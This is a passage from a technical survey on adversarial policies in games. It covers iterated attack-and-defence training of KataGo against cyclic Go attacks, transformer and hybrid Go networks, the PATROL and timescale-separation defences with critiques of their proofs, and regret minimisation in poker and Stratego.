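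Patching a known attack takes little computation. KataGo's training used about 8,000 GPU-days between the December and May networks. If 0.3% of that went into games from chosen positions, the patch took about 24 GPU-days, less than a tenth of what the next attack took. But each new attack needed only a variation not yet in the training data. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, and separately a different kind of network, but new adversaries beat both.

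In May 2024, KataGo also began releasing stronger, larger networks, with 28 blocks of layers instead of 18. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because their software would have needed substantial changes to run them. Their results therefore don't show whether a newly trained adversary would beat these networks. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game series against KataGo 2–1. According to The Korea Times, he played ordinary strong Go with a two-stone handicap, so the series did not test this vulnerability.

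## Go: nine rounds of attack and defence, and a different network

David Wu patched KataGo whenever outsiders found a new attack, so months passed between rounds. Tseng and colleagues automated this process to find out whether enough rounds would leave no new attacks to find. For nine rounds, they alternated between training the victim against an adversary and training the adversary against the victim. They then attacked the final victim with adversaries it had not trained against. They also built a strong Go program with a different type of neural network, to test whether the weakness to cyclic attacks comes from the type KataGo uses.

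### How each round worked

The first victim was the June 2022 KataGo network, and the first adversary was the original cyclic one, which beat that network in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. In round 1, the victim trained against this adversary and became v1. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of v1 and became a1. These two steps were repeated through round 9, which produced v9 and a9. No victim trained against a9, which served as a test of v9.

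The victim played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. It learned from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so the share of move examples that came from self-play was

(2 × 82) / (2 × 82 + 18) = 90%.

Tseng and colleagues chose this share after trial runs. With 80% or less, the network often did much worse against its earlier version, and with 95% or more it learned to beat the adversary more slowly. At 90%, the remaining 10% of games were adversarial, still far more than the few tenths of a percent in KataGo's official run.

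Each victim trained until its win rate levelled off. Each adversary moved on to a victim with more visits once it won often enough, usually 75% of games. Its training ended when it reached a target number of victim visits or used up its compute budget. The table lists the compute used in each round, the most search the adversary faced in training, and the distinctive features of the attack it learned.

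| Round | Training the victim, GPU-days | Training the adversary, GPU-days | Victim's highest visits | The adversary's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Small living group inside the ring |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Very large group inside |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | Smaller ring, nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Small inside group at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
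| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | Similar, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Little change |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Inside group with one to three kos |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Usually one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Four-stone diamond inside |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | | |

(A ko is a spot where the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever if the rules allowed it.)

Round 4 took a lot of compute, partly because of a poor training schedule. The adversary trained first against unfinished versions of v4 and then against the finished v4 at 64 visits, where it won only about 5% of games. It made better progress after Tseng and colleagues restarted its training against v4 at 4 visits. They estimate that starting with 4 visits would have saved 420 GPU-days.

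### Newer players beat older ones

Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every victim, with the victims using 4, 16 and 256 visits. An adversary could usually beat the victim it had trained against, particularly at 16 visits or fewer, as well as earlier victims. The victims remained vulnerable at 4 visits, but a victim with at least 16 usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its training adversary.

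The victims could still beat earlier adversaries, whereas the humanoid runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker after single fine-tuning. One likely reason is that KataGo trains on a window of recent games, which in this experiment started at 68 million training examples. The window was large enough to hold the games from all nine rounds, so v9 was still learning from games against the original adversary while it trained against a8. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it helped.

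The victims had old games in their training data to help them retain what they had learned, but the adversaries' windows were too small to keep such games. Games from one round dropped out completely during the next, yet the new adversaries still beat the old victims, so the attacks carried over to earlier victims without continued practice.

Newer players beat older ones on both sides, with no cycle, which resembles steady progress. But every adversary in the comparison descended from the one before it, and several had trained only against victims that barely searched, so the comparison cannot show how v9 would fare against an adversary with a different training history.

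Few victims reached a 100% win rate even against the adversary they were training to beat. The first victim's win rate had levelled off after 14 of its 61 GPU-days, and the rest of the run was an attempt to eliminate the remaining losses. In the ninth round, v9's win rate in training games against a8 levelled off at about 97%. Tseng and colleagues describe the adversaries' strategy as weak and degenerate, so a superhuman program should not lose to it at all.

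### How robust was the final victim?

Although v9 beat every adversary up to a8, it lost 59% of games to a9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The introduction to the 2025 version of Tseng and colleagues' paper gives a9's win rate as 90% but doesn't state how many visits v9 used. Given the 59% result, the higher figure must come from games in which v9 used fewer than 4,096 visits.

Training a9 took 7,337 GPU-days, counting the original cyclic adversary and all nine rounds of attack. That is 26% of the 28,296 GPU-days used to train v9, counting the original KataGo network, the nine rounds of defence and all the adversaries v9 trained against. The last round of attack took only 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6% of v9's total, but an outside attacker would not have had a8 to start from.

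The training also made v9 weaker in ordinary play. The undefended network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate v9's Elo rating at 5,017, which is 107 points below the undefended network's but still more than 1,000 above the best human player's. Some of this loss may have other causes, because they trained v9 under a single rule set and switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, including handicap games, to simplify the software.

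### Two fresh adversaries

Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries directly against v9, without access to v1 to v8. One started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings, and the other started from the fully trained version.

| Adversary | Starting point | Further training, GPU-days | Total compute, as a share of v9's | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
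|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Early checkpoint | 1,237 | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Stalling | Original cyclic adversary | 211 | 9% | 91% | 5% |

The first adversary is named after atari, the Go term for a group with one liberty left. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, where v9 could capture them on the next move. It also encourages v9 to build a ring that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint consists of two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points. This normally connects the pairs securely, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner can play on the other.

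A game on the researchers' web page *Iterated adversarial training* shows how this connection becomes a liability. The first joint appears at move 24 and the ring by move 102. The adversary then surrounds the ring over more than 100 moves and, at move 217, threatens to split a joint. Over the next few moves v9 keeps connecting, each time using up one of the ring's liberties. After v9 connects at move 222, the adversary captures the whole ring. Capturing one of the adversary's exposed stones instead would have prevented this.

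The stalling adversary passes on its first few moves. When v9 is White, it could win at once by passing in reply, because White gets points for moving second, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Turning off the setting defeats this adversary. Tseng and colleagues expect they would have found a different one if they had trained with the setting off.

Both adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than v9's 512, but tests with less search suggest that this difference alone doesn't explain their wins. The atari adversary still won 13% of games with no search at all, and the stalling adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

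More search protected v9 much better than it had protected the original network. The atari adversary beat v9 in over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the original network. Reaching a similar level at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute, and the adversary then stopped improving. The original adversary, by contrast, quickly became effective at high visits once it found the cyclic attack.

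This doesn't establish that v9 is safe when it searches for longer. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked, so a flat training curve may not last. The stronger evidence against v9 is that a9 won 42% of games when v9 used 65,536 visits, although a9 had never trained against more than 512.

It is unclear why a9 remained effective at high visits while the other two did not. It may have helped that a9 had a larger training budget, or that it started from an adversary that already worked against a victim with a lot of search. However, the stalling adversary also started from such an adversary and still failed at high visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict.

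### Small variations in the same attack

All nine adversaries in the main experiment and both fresh ones captured rings. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside them. For example, a9 makes a diamond of four stones in the open and lets v9 surround it.

Capturing the weak group inside the ring is usually enough to stop any of these attacks, and Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur who knew how to stop one version would almost certainly know how to stop them all. But the trained victims had to learn a defence again when the adversary changed the details.

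Training against one attack gave some protection against others. Tseng and colleagues tested the victims against a cyclic adversary that none of them had trained against, the one trained to beat KataGo's December 2023 network. The victims improved against this adversary from the original network through v4, then levelled off. It won only 5% of games against v9. But KataGo's year of training on chosen positions gave the December 2023 network less protection against a9. Without further training, a9 won 66% of games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

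The early rounds of training therefore gave the victims some protection against attacks they had not seen. The later rounds added none against this adversary, even though they used different rings. Either those rings were too similar for the network to learn anything new from them, or it learned each pattern separately instead of learning what they had in common.

### Replacing the convolutional network

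KataGo and the other programs known to lose to cyclic attacks appear to use convolutional networks, although two are closed-source. In a convolutional layer, each point on the board receives information from a small area around it, so information about distant stones has to pass through several layers. Such a network might therefore learn to judge groups by local features and miss that a group forms a ring.

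Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two points by two and can combine information from any of them in every layer. They left the rest of the program essentially unchanged. The transformer learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied the weakness from KataGo's games.

Their largest transformer had 16 layers and 29 million parameters. At 32,768 visits, its estimated strength was close to that of the best human players. It reached ninth place on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the researchers' website, it lost the other game after mishandling a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. KataGo once had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by adding positions by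 hand, but the transformer had not trained on those positions. It won the rematch, in which its opponent agreed to avoid the opening.

The transformer was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After about 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, a setting that Tseng and colleagues estimate is superhuman. Pelrine, who had reproduced the earlier attacks, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found this attack the easiest to carry out.

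Capturing the group inside the ring did not always save the transformer. In one game, it captured that group at move 255, but the adversary played back into the space and built another group. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

The attack used a lot of compute relative to the victim's training. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the transformer needed 563 GPU-days with efficient settings, so the adversary's further training used 73% as much. Including the original adversary's training, the attack used 4.7 times the transformer's compute. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much compute it would take to attack a transformer trained for as long as KataGo.

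A small convolutional network, trained in the same way for comparison, was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that attack does not depend on a flaw specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and more vulnerable as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust.

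The transformer's adversary also beat it on a 13-by-13 board, where rings are shorter. This is evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to follow a large ring around the board. Tseng and colleagues also constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. Moving one stone to break the ring lowered this to 1.7%, which was correct. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly too.

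These results show that the weakness can occur without convolutional layers. A much deeper transformer, or another design, might still avoid it. Among convolutional networks, the design seems to have little effect on how quickly a network learns to resist attack. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo networks of three designs learned to resist the original adversary at about the same rate per training example.

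### A network with both kinds of layer

Combining convolutional and transformer blocks may help more than using either alone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes ResTNet, which places transformer blocks between convolutional ones. The convolutional blocks detect local patterns, and the transformer blocks relate them across the board.

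The arrangement of blocks affected playing strength. On a 9-by-9 board, a network of six convolutional blocks won 54.6% of games against a set of KataGo networks, and one with six transformer blocks won 39.9%. The best mixture had two convolutional blocks followed by a transformer block, with that sequence appearing twice, and won 60.8%. A mixture that began with a transformer block won only 43.9%, perhaps because the network has to detect local patterns before it can combine them.

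For the full-sized board, Ju and colleagues compared a ten-block ResTNet with a ten-block convolutional network. They trained both on a million games between strong human players, because self-play would have taken too much compute, then tested them on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied from the original cyclic attack. The mean squared error in recognising rings was 1.07 for ResTNet, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network, and what Ju and colleagues call the attack probability was 23.9%, compared with 70.4%.

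This is a substantial improvement against a known attack. KataGo's May 2023 network also resisted the original adversary, but only until that adversary trained further. A test on 24 recorded games cannot show whether ResTNet would resist such an adversary any better, since an adversary trained against ResTNet could look for rings that the network misjudges.

### Why rings might be hard to recognise

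According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer suggested that the network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on larger groups. He attributed the rule to the convolutional design, but a transformer could learn a similar one, because it doesn't have to use information from the whole board if a local rule works in almost every training game.

The 11-by-11 position suggests that the group's size does not fully explain the error. Moving one stone corrected the network's evaluation, even though the group remained almost as large. The ring shape could also cause errors if a network estimates a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. That information could travel all the way round the ring and return to where it started, and the network might then count the same liberty or eye twice. This example is hypothetical,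 and the experiments do not establish that KataGo's network works this way.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. If neither copy of the agent tries to build and capture rings, the network gets little training in evaluating them.

This explains why the original network was weak, but not why nine rounds of games against ring-building adversaries failed to fix it. By then, v9 had seen many rings, though their variety may have been too narrow, since each adversary tended to settle on a few shapes. Self-play is also an incomplete explanation, because Ju and colleagues' convolutional network had learned from human games and its attack probability was still 70.4%. Human games may contain too few large rings for a network to learn from, in which case the common factor would be missing examples rather than self-play.

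A broader explanation is that deep networks learn whatever distinguishes the examples they have seen, which may differ from the concept a person would learn. Tseng and colleagues leave this open as an alternative to blaming self-play. It fits the fact that the victims learned to counter one version of the attack at a time, but it is hard to test because every strong program they examined used deep learning.

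A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post that summarises the research, suggests that the search is at fault instead. The attacks may delay the loss for so many moves that the network fails to detect the danger, and the search then explores too little of the line of play that would reveal it. This would explain why v9 resisted the atari adversary at 4,096 visits but not at 512. It does not explain why the network evaluates the position wrongly.

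These explanations suggest different remedies. If the network lacks examples, training against more varied opponents should help. If it learns a local rule despite having many examples, developers may need to change its design or what it is trained to predict. They could test the first explanation by training a network on a large set of rings of many different shapes, then attacking it with a new adversary. If that adversary still won with another small variation, a lack of examples would be a less convincing explanation.

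### The cost of finding attacks

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train the victims. Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in round 4, but the ratio would still have been almost 17 to 1. The victim quickly learns to beat a fixed adversary, while the adversary has to find an attack that works and then keep it working as the victim searches more.

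In this method, the defender has to train both the victims and the adversaries. Producing v9 from the original network and adversary took 282 GPU-days of victim training and 4,109 GPU-days of adversary training for a1 to a8. An attacker who already had the original adversary then needed only 211 more GPU-days to win 91% of games against v9 at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because learning each defence takes little compute. If they could find attacks with less compute too, they could train the victim against a much larger and more varied collection. One of their suggestions is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activations directly instead of searching for a sequence of moves that would have a similar effect. Whether these disturbances would resemble a realistic Go attack remains to be tested.

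They also suggest methods that look for weaknesses throughout training, such as PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. A different approach would let the victim keep learning during an attack.

Such experiments would take less compute on small boards, but small boards can make a program look more robust than it is. The cyclic attack by a9 started winning on 11-by-11 boards, while the atari adversary's attack worked only at 15 by 15 and above. On very small boards, KataGo may play almost perfectly. Tseng and colleagues recommend a board of at least 13 by 13 when the full 19-by-19 game takes too much compute.

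## Defences with convergence proofs

An agent trained against many adversaries might still have a weakness that a new one can exploit. A mathematical proof could in principle cover all adversaries at once. Two groups have published training methods that they describe as provable defences against adversarial policies. Both prove that, under certain conditions, their training procedure approaches a policy whose worst-case result is as good as possible. Neither proof applies directly to a finished network, so an agent trained under other conditions has no guarantee.

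### How PATROL works

In *PATROL*, Guo and colleagues treat the contest between victim and attacker as a two-player zero-sum Markov game. Write V(π₁, π₂) for player 1's expected total reward. The policies π₁* and π₂* are in equilibrium if, for all alternatives π₁ and π₂,

V(π₁, π₂*) ≤ V(π₁*, π₂*) ≤ V(π₁*, π₂).

The right-hand inequality is what protects player 1 from an attacker. PATROL searches for such a pair as follows:

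1. Start with K policies for each player, arranged in pairs.
2. For each policy, find the strongest opponent among the other player's K policies.
3. Train the policy against that opponent for a while, using PPO, the algorithm behind the humanoid attacks.
4. Play more games and update a network that estimates V.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then play all the policies against one another and keep the strongest for each player.

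Training aims to shrink the gap

G = V(strongest opponent of π₂, π₂) − V(π₁, strongest opponent of π₁).

If the strongest opponents were true best responses, G would be the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, which is zero only at equilibrium. By the theorem, if the learning rate is bounded and V is smooth and differentiable, training converges to a pair that satisfies both inequalities to within ε, the error in the estimate of V. The number of games needed grows as 1/ε².

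The guaranteed reward depends on the game and can be low. In *You Shall Not Pass*, PATROL's player 1 won only 24% of games against PATROL's player 2. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot promise any particular win rate.

### Gaps in the PATROL proof

The two-digit game described earlier satisfies the theorem's stated conditions but not its conclusion. In that game, 00 beats 01 and 10 but loses to 11. An agent writes each digit independently, choosing 1 with probability *x*. Suppose K is 2 and all four policies start at *x* = 0.1. Small training steps push them all towards 00. They then draw every game against one another, so G is zero and training stops, but an attacker who writes 11 beats them every time.

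The proof assumes that with a "reasonable large" K, the strongest opponent in the population is also the strongest possible opponent. That assumption fails here, and adding policies that start in the same place would not help. The experiments used K = 2.

The proof also claims that each training step brings the policies closer to equilibrium. This relies on the inequality

g · (π₁ − π₁*) ≤ V(π₁, π₂) − V(π₁*, π₂),

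where g is the gradient of V with respect to π₁. The inequality holds if V is concave in π₁, which rules out local optima that are worse than the global one. But Guo and colleagues claim that their theorem covers functions that are not concave, and they derive the inequality from one that concerns only the next training step. In the two-digit game, an agent at *x* = 0 facing 00 has a gradient of −2, and the equilibrium is at *x* = 1. The left side is then 2 and the right side is −1, so the inequality fails.

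The proof also doesn't show that the estimate of V is accurate. It cites a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate the true function, but training may not find that network. The training games also come from the current policies, whereas the guarantee has to cover opponents that don't appear in those games.

Guo and colleagues tested PATROL on seven small games with known solutions and report that it reached equilibrium in all of them, while self-play and fictitious play often failed to settle. In one game, player 1 chooses *x* to minimise

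*x*³ − 9*x*² − 2*y*²*x*³,

player 2 chooses *y* to maximise it, and both numbers lie between −50 and 50. The paper gives the equilibrium as *x* = 6, *y* = 0, where the function equals −108. But player 1 could switch to *x* = −50 and reduce it to −147,500, so this is only a local equilibrium. (The table may contain misprints, since another listed equilibrium lies outside the range given for its game.) As printed, the example shows PATROL converging to the kind of local solution that the theorem is supposed to exclude.

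Guo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not extend to turn-based games, so even a repaired proof would not cover Go or poker. They still expect the training method to work in such games as an empirical defence.

### PATROL in the larger games

The experiments provide better evidence for PATROL than the theorem does. Guo and colleagues trained agents for StarCraft II, a simulated game of Pong, and the four humanoid and ant games, then played most of them against ready-made agents from outside the experiment. The table gives the outside agent's win rate, so lower figures are better for the trained agent.

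| Game | Against player 1: PATROL / self-play | Against player 2: PATROL / self-play |
|---|---|---|
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 32% / 38% | 13% / 28% |
| *Kick and Defend* | 30% / 50% | 12% / 52% |
| *Sumo Humans* | 21% / 52% | 14% / 26% |
| *Sumo Ants* | 21% / 22% | 24% / 25% |
| Pong | 47% / 52% | 48% / 54% |

PATROL did at least as well as self-play against normal opponents, whereas plain fine-tuning had often made agents worse against them. StarCraft II had no outside agent to test against, but PATROL's agents won 76% and 74% of games there against agents trained by self-play. Training took longer with PATROL, at 41.5 hours instead of 24 in *You Shall Not Pass*.

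Only part of the improvement seems to come from choosing the strongest opponent. With K = 1, PATROL has no choice of opponent, yet its player 1 won 33% of games against the self-play opponent in *You Shall Not Pass*, compared with 18% for an agent trained by self-play. PATROL's win rate rose to 42% with K = 2 and 44% with K = 3.

Guo and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the finished agents, a test that the fine-tuned humanoids had failed. They used the original attack and the 2021 attack that rewards the adversary for changing the victim's actions. With both attacks, adversaries won less often against PATROL's agents than against agents trained by self-play, though the difference in *Sumo Ants* was small. The adversaries trained against PATROL's agents also did not behave strangely, unlike those trained against self-play agents.

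On average, the new adversaries won less often than the opponent that had trained alongside the PATROL agent. Guo and colleagues interpret this as confirming their guarantee. But it also means that the attacks did not find the best response, because the training opponent was already stronger. The results support the claim that PATROL makes agents harder to exploit with these attacks, but they do not show how much a better attacker could gain.

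### An attacker with partial control

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who only partly controls the victim's opponent, as might happen in a hijacking. At each step, the opponent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise:

actual policy = (1 − ε) × normal policy + ε × attacker's policy.

The attack budget, ε, is unrelated to the ε in PATROL's theorem. A budget of 1 gives the attacker full control, as in the earlier attacks. The attacker tries only to minimise the victim's reward, so the contest between them is zero-sum even if the two agents would normally cooperate.

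A smaller budget limits both the damage and the evidence an attack leaves. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the game discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the attack changes the victim's expected total reward by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

Liu and colleagues also bound the change in how often play visits each state. Added up over all states, the change is at most

2γε / (1 − γ).

These bounds are loose in long games. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the total reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound on damage is informative only when ε is below 0.005. The total change in visits cannot exceed 2, so the bound on that change is informative only up to about ε = 0.01. A third result is more useful. On any single step, the attack changes the probabilities of what the victim sees next by at most ε in total variation distance. An observer who watches many steps could still gather enough evidence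 to notice the attack.

The experiments used much larger budgets. In RoboSumo, a wrestling game between many-legged robots, Liu and colleagues compared two attackers with the same win rate, one with a budget of 0.2 and one with full control. The limited attacker changed the distribution of the victim's observations much less, so a detector that looks for unusual positions may miss an attacker that intervenes only some of the time.

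### Why the attacker should learn faster

Liu and colleagues want the victim to maximise its reward against the most damaging attacker within the budget. They call the negative of that worst-case reward the victim's exploitability. Their definition differs from the one used so far only by the value of the game, so the same policy minimises both.

Alternating rounds of ordinary training can cycle between strategies. The first algorithm avoids this by having the attacker find a complete best response before each small update to the victim. For example, the rock-paper-scissors policy used earlier plays the three moves with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacker's best response is paper, so the victim shifts, say, 0.03 of probability from rock to scissors, and its exploitability falls from 0.30 to 0.24. After five such steps, its probabilities are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 and its exploitability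 is 0.05. The attacker then switches to rock, and the victim starts shifting towards paper. Because the victim moves in small steps against an up-to-date attacker, it stays close to equilibrium instead of jumping from one pure strategy to the next.

Finding a complete best response before every update takes a lot of computation in a large game. In the second algorithm, both sides take small steps, but the attacker has a much larger learning rate, so it stays close to a best response as the victim changes. Liu and colleagues call this timescale separation.

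Both algorithms provably bring the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, to within δ of the lowest possible value. For the first algorithm, the number of updates grows as 1/δ². The second needs learning rates proportional to δ⁴ for the attacker and δ⁸ for the victim, so halving δ divides the attacker's rate by 16 and the victim's by 256. It also multiplies the number of updates in the proof by about a thousand.

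### What this proof requires

Liu and colleagues' proof covers only policies stored as tables, with a separate probability for each action in each state. With these policies, whenever some change would improve the victim's result against a fixed attacker, a small change in the right direction also improves it. This property lets the proof reach a global solution even though the reward function is not concave. In the two-digit game, an agent with separate probabilities for 00, 01, 10 and 11 would not get stuck at 00, because it could raise the probability of 11 alone and start winning at once.

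Changing a neural network's weights for one situation generally changes its behaviour in others, so it may settle on a local solution. A table couldn't replace the network in Go, because the game has far too many positions to store.

The bound on training time also depends on how often play visits each state relative to how often games begin there. If play reaches a state in which no game begins, the bound becomes infinite. Every ordinary game of Go begins with an empty board, so the theorem gives no finite bound on training time for Go, even with a table large enough to hold every position.

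The guarantee applies to the average over training, so the algorithm outputs a version of the victim chosen at random from its training history. The last version could be worse than average. Liu and colleagues suggest that regularisation could extend the guarantee to the last version, and that the proof could allow for gradients estimated from sampled games.

Their first experiment used Kuhn poker, which is small enough to compute an exact best response. The algorithm with complete best responses reached the lowest exploitability, and the version with two learning rates came close when the attacker's learning rate was high enough. This supports the reasoning behind the method, but the agents used neural networks and the game has hidden cards, so the theorem doesn't cover this experiment either.

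In RoboSumo, victims trained for 30 million timesteps, and fresh adversaries then trained against them for 20 million. The adversaries did worse against victims trained with two learning rates than against victims from single-rate adversarial training, self-play or fictitious play. The next table gives the adversaries' scores, counting a draw as half a win.

| Budget assumed in training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
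|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

When both players control the same kind of robot, a true best response scores at least 0.50. An adversary with full control scored only 0.50 against the victim trained for that budget, so this attack revealed no measurable weakness, though a stronger one might.

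Training for a budget of 0.3 gave the best protection against that budget, but an attacker with full control then scored 0.71. A developer who doesn't know how much control an attacker will have would do better to train for full control, which raised the attacker's score at a budget of 0.3 only from 0.38 to 0.44. Liu and colleagues do not report how the victims did against entirely normal opponents, so the effect on ordinary play is unclear.

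### Adding a bystander

A two-player proof covers only attacks by the other player. Peng and colleagues tested PATROL in 2025 against their neutral bystanders, which earn rewards for harming the victim or delaying its task. The bystanders cannot see the whole map or the victim's rewards, so a network that processes sequences estimates their reward at each step from what they have observed. The network learns to make these estimates add up to a total based on the game's outcome. On a StarCraft II map with eight marines on each side, training the bystanders with the estimated reward took 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million for the reward used in earlier attacks.

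Peng and colleagues tested PATROL on a simpler map, where the victim controls one marine, the game's built-in program controls the enemy, and the attacker controls neutral marines. The figures in their table of defences are unlabelled but appear to be the victim's win rates. The result for the undefended victim comes from their main experiment on the same map.

| Victim | No attack | Under attack |
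|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 4% |
| PATROL | 98% | 82% |
| PATROL, after retraining the adversaries | 98% | 38% |

PATROL initially protected the victim well and barely reduced its performance in normal play. Simple retraining on a harder map raised the victim's win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but reduced its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

Peng and colleagues retrained the adversaries "under modified adversarial density", which presumably means that they also changed the number of neutral marines. They did not test retrained adversaries at the original density, so either change could have caused the drop from 82% to 38%. They also describe PATROL as a Stackelberg model, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds, whereas Guo and colleagues search for a Nash equilibrium. This raises some doubt about how closely the test followed the original method.

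PATROL's theorem would not rule out either explanation. An equilibrium between the victim and its enemy protects the victim from anything the enemy does, as long as the rest of the game stays the same. A moving bystander changes which states follow from the two players' actions, so the victim is playing a different game.

A developer could restore the two-player form by treating the built-in enemy as part of the environment and the bystanders as a single opponent. Liu and colleagues' model allows this when one attacker controls several agents. But the developer has to fix the number of bystanders before training, since adding another would change the game again. Liu and colleagues leave several independent attackers, each with its own goal, to future work.

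## Poker and Stratego: training towards an equilibrium

Most of the defences described so far involve finding opponents that beat the agent and training against them. Researchers working on poker and Stratego have instead changed how an agent learns from playing itself, so that self-play approaches an equilibrium and leaves the agent with few weaknesses to exploit. In one large poker game, even a perfect attacker would win almost nothing against the resulting agent. Stratego is far larger, and the published results don't show how close its best programs are to equilibrium.

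### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A player's regret for an action is how much more they would have scored by always choosing it over all the games so far. Suppose a player's rock loses to paper in the first game. Paper would have drawn, scoring one point more, and scissors would have won, scoring two more, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a rule called regret matching, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, so their next move is paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with 2/3.

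Low regret leads to low exploitability. Suppose two learners play each other for *T* rounds, the first wins an average of *w* per round from the second, and their average regrets per round are *r*₁ and *r*₂. The best fixed policy against the second learner's average policy would have earned *w* + *r*₁ per round, and the best one against the first learner's would have earned −*w* + *r*₂. Adding these cancels both *w* and the value of the game, so the exploitabilities of the two average policies add up to exactly *r*₁ + *r*₂. Regret matching keeps total regret below a constant multiple of √*T*, so average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*.

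A poker policy specifies how to act in every information state, so there are far too many policies to track a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies regret matching separately in each information state. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's play would lead to that state if the player were trying to reach it. Keeping these separate regrets low also keeps the whole policy's regret low.

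### Solving limit hold'em

A later version, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero. If an action has a total regret of −100, plain CFR will not try it again until that total rises above zero, whereas CFR+ returns to it as soon as it starts doing well. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) describes CFR+ as at least ten times faster than plain CFR in many cases. Both have the same best proven bound, under which halving the exploitability takes four times as many rounds.

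In 2015, Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. According to *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024), they reduced exploitability to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. With a big blind of $10, a perfect opponent would win about one cent per hand on average, whereas a player who folded every hand would lose an average of $7.50.

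This figure covers every possible adversary because it comes from an exact best response. It also doesn't depend on the theory behind CFR+, whose original proof had a gap. The proof relied on a standard link between regret and exploitability that holds when both players update at the same time, but CFR+ updates them in turn. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired the proof and recovered the original bound.

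### Why larger games need something else

CFR stores regrets and probabilities for every information state. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019), so storing one four-byte number for each would take about 1.3 petabytes before compression. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. This game is too large to store in any table. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts its game tree at about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, with about 10⁶⁶ possible pairs of starting arrangements.

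A neural network can replace the table, but then the agent has to learn from sampled games. If a policy chooses an action once in 100 games, the simplest correction counts each sampled result of that action 100 times. After three such actions in a row, one game counts a million times, so the network learns from extremely noisy data. Rudolph and colleagues note that a newer method, ESCHER, avoids this weighting but has to collect its data with random play, so it has trouble reaching enough of the situations that matter. CFR's guarantee also applies only to the average policy, which brings back the storage problem of fictitious play.

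Strong no-limit poker programs handle the size of the game by searching from the current position, which requires tracking every hand a player might hold, of which Texas hold'em has 1,326. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) count more than 10³³ possible piece configurations in Stratego, too many for the same approach.

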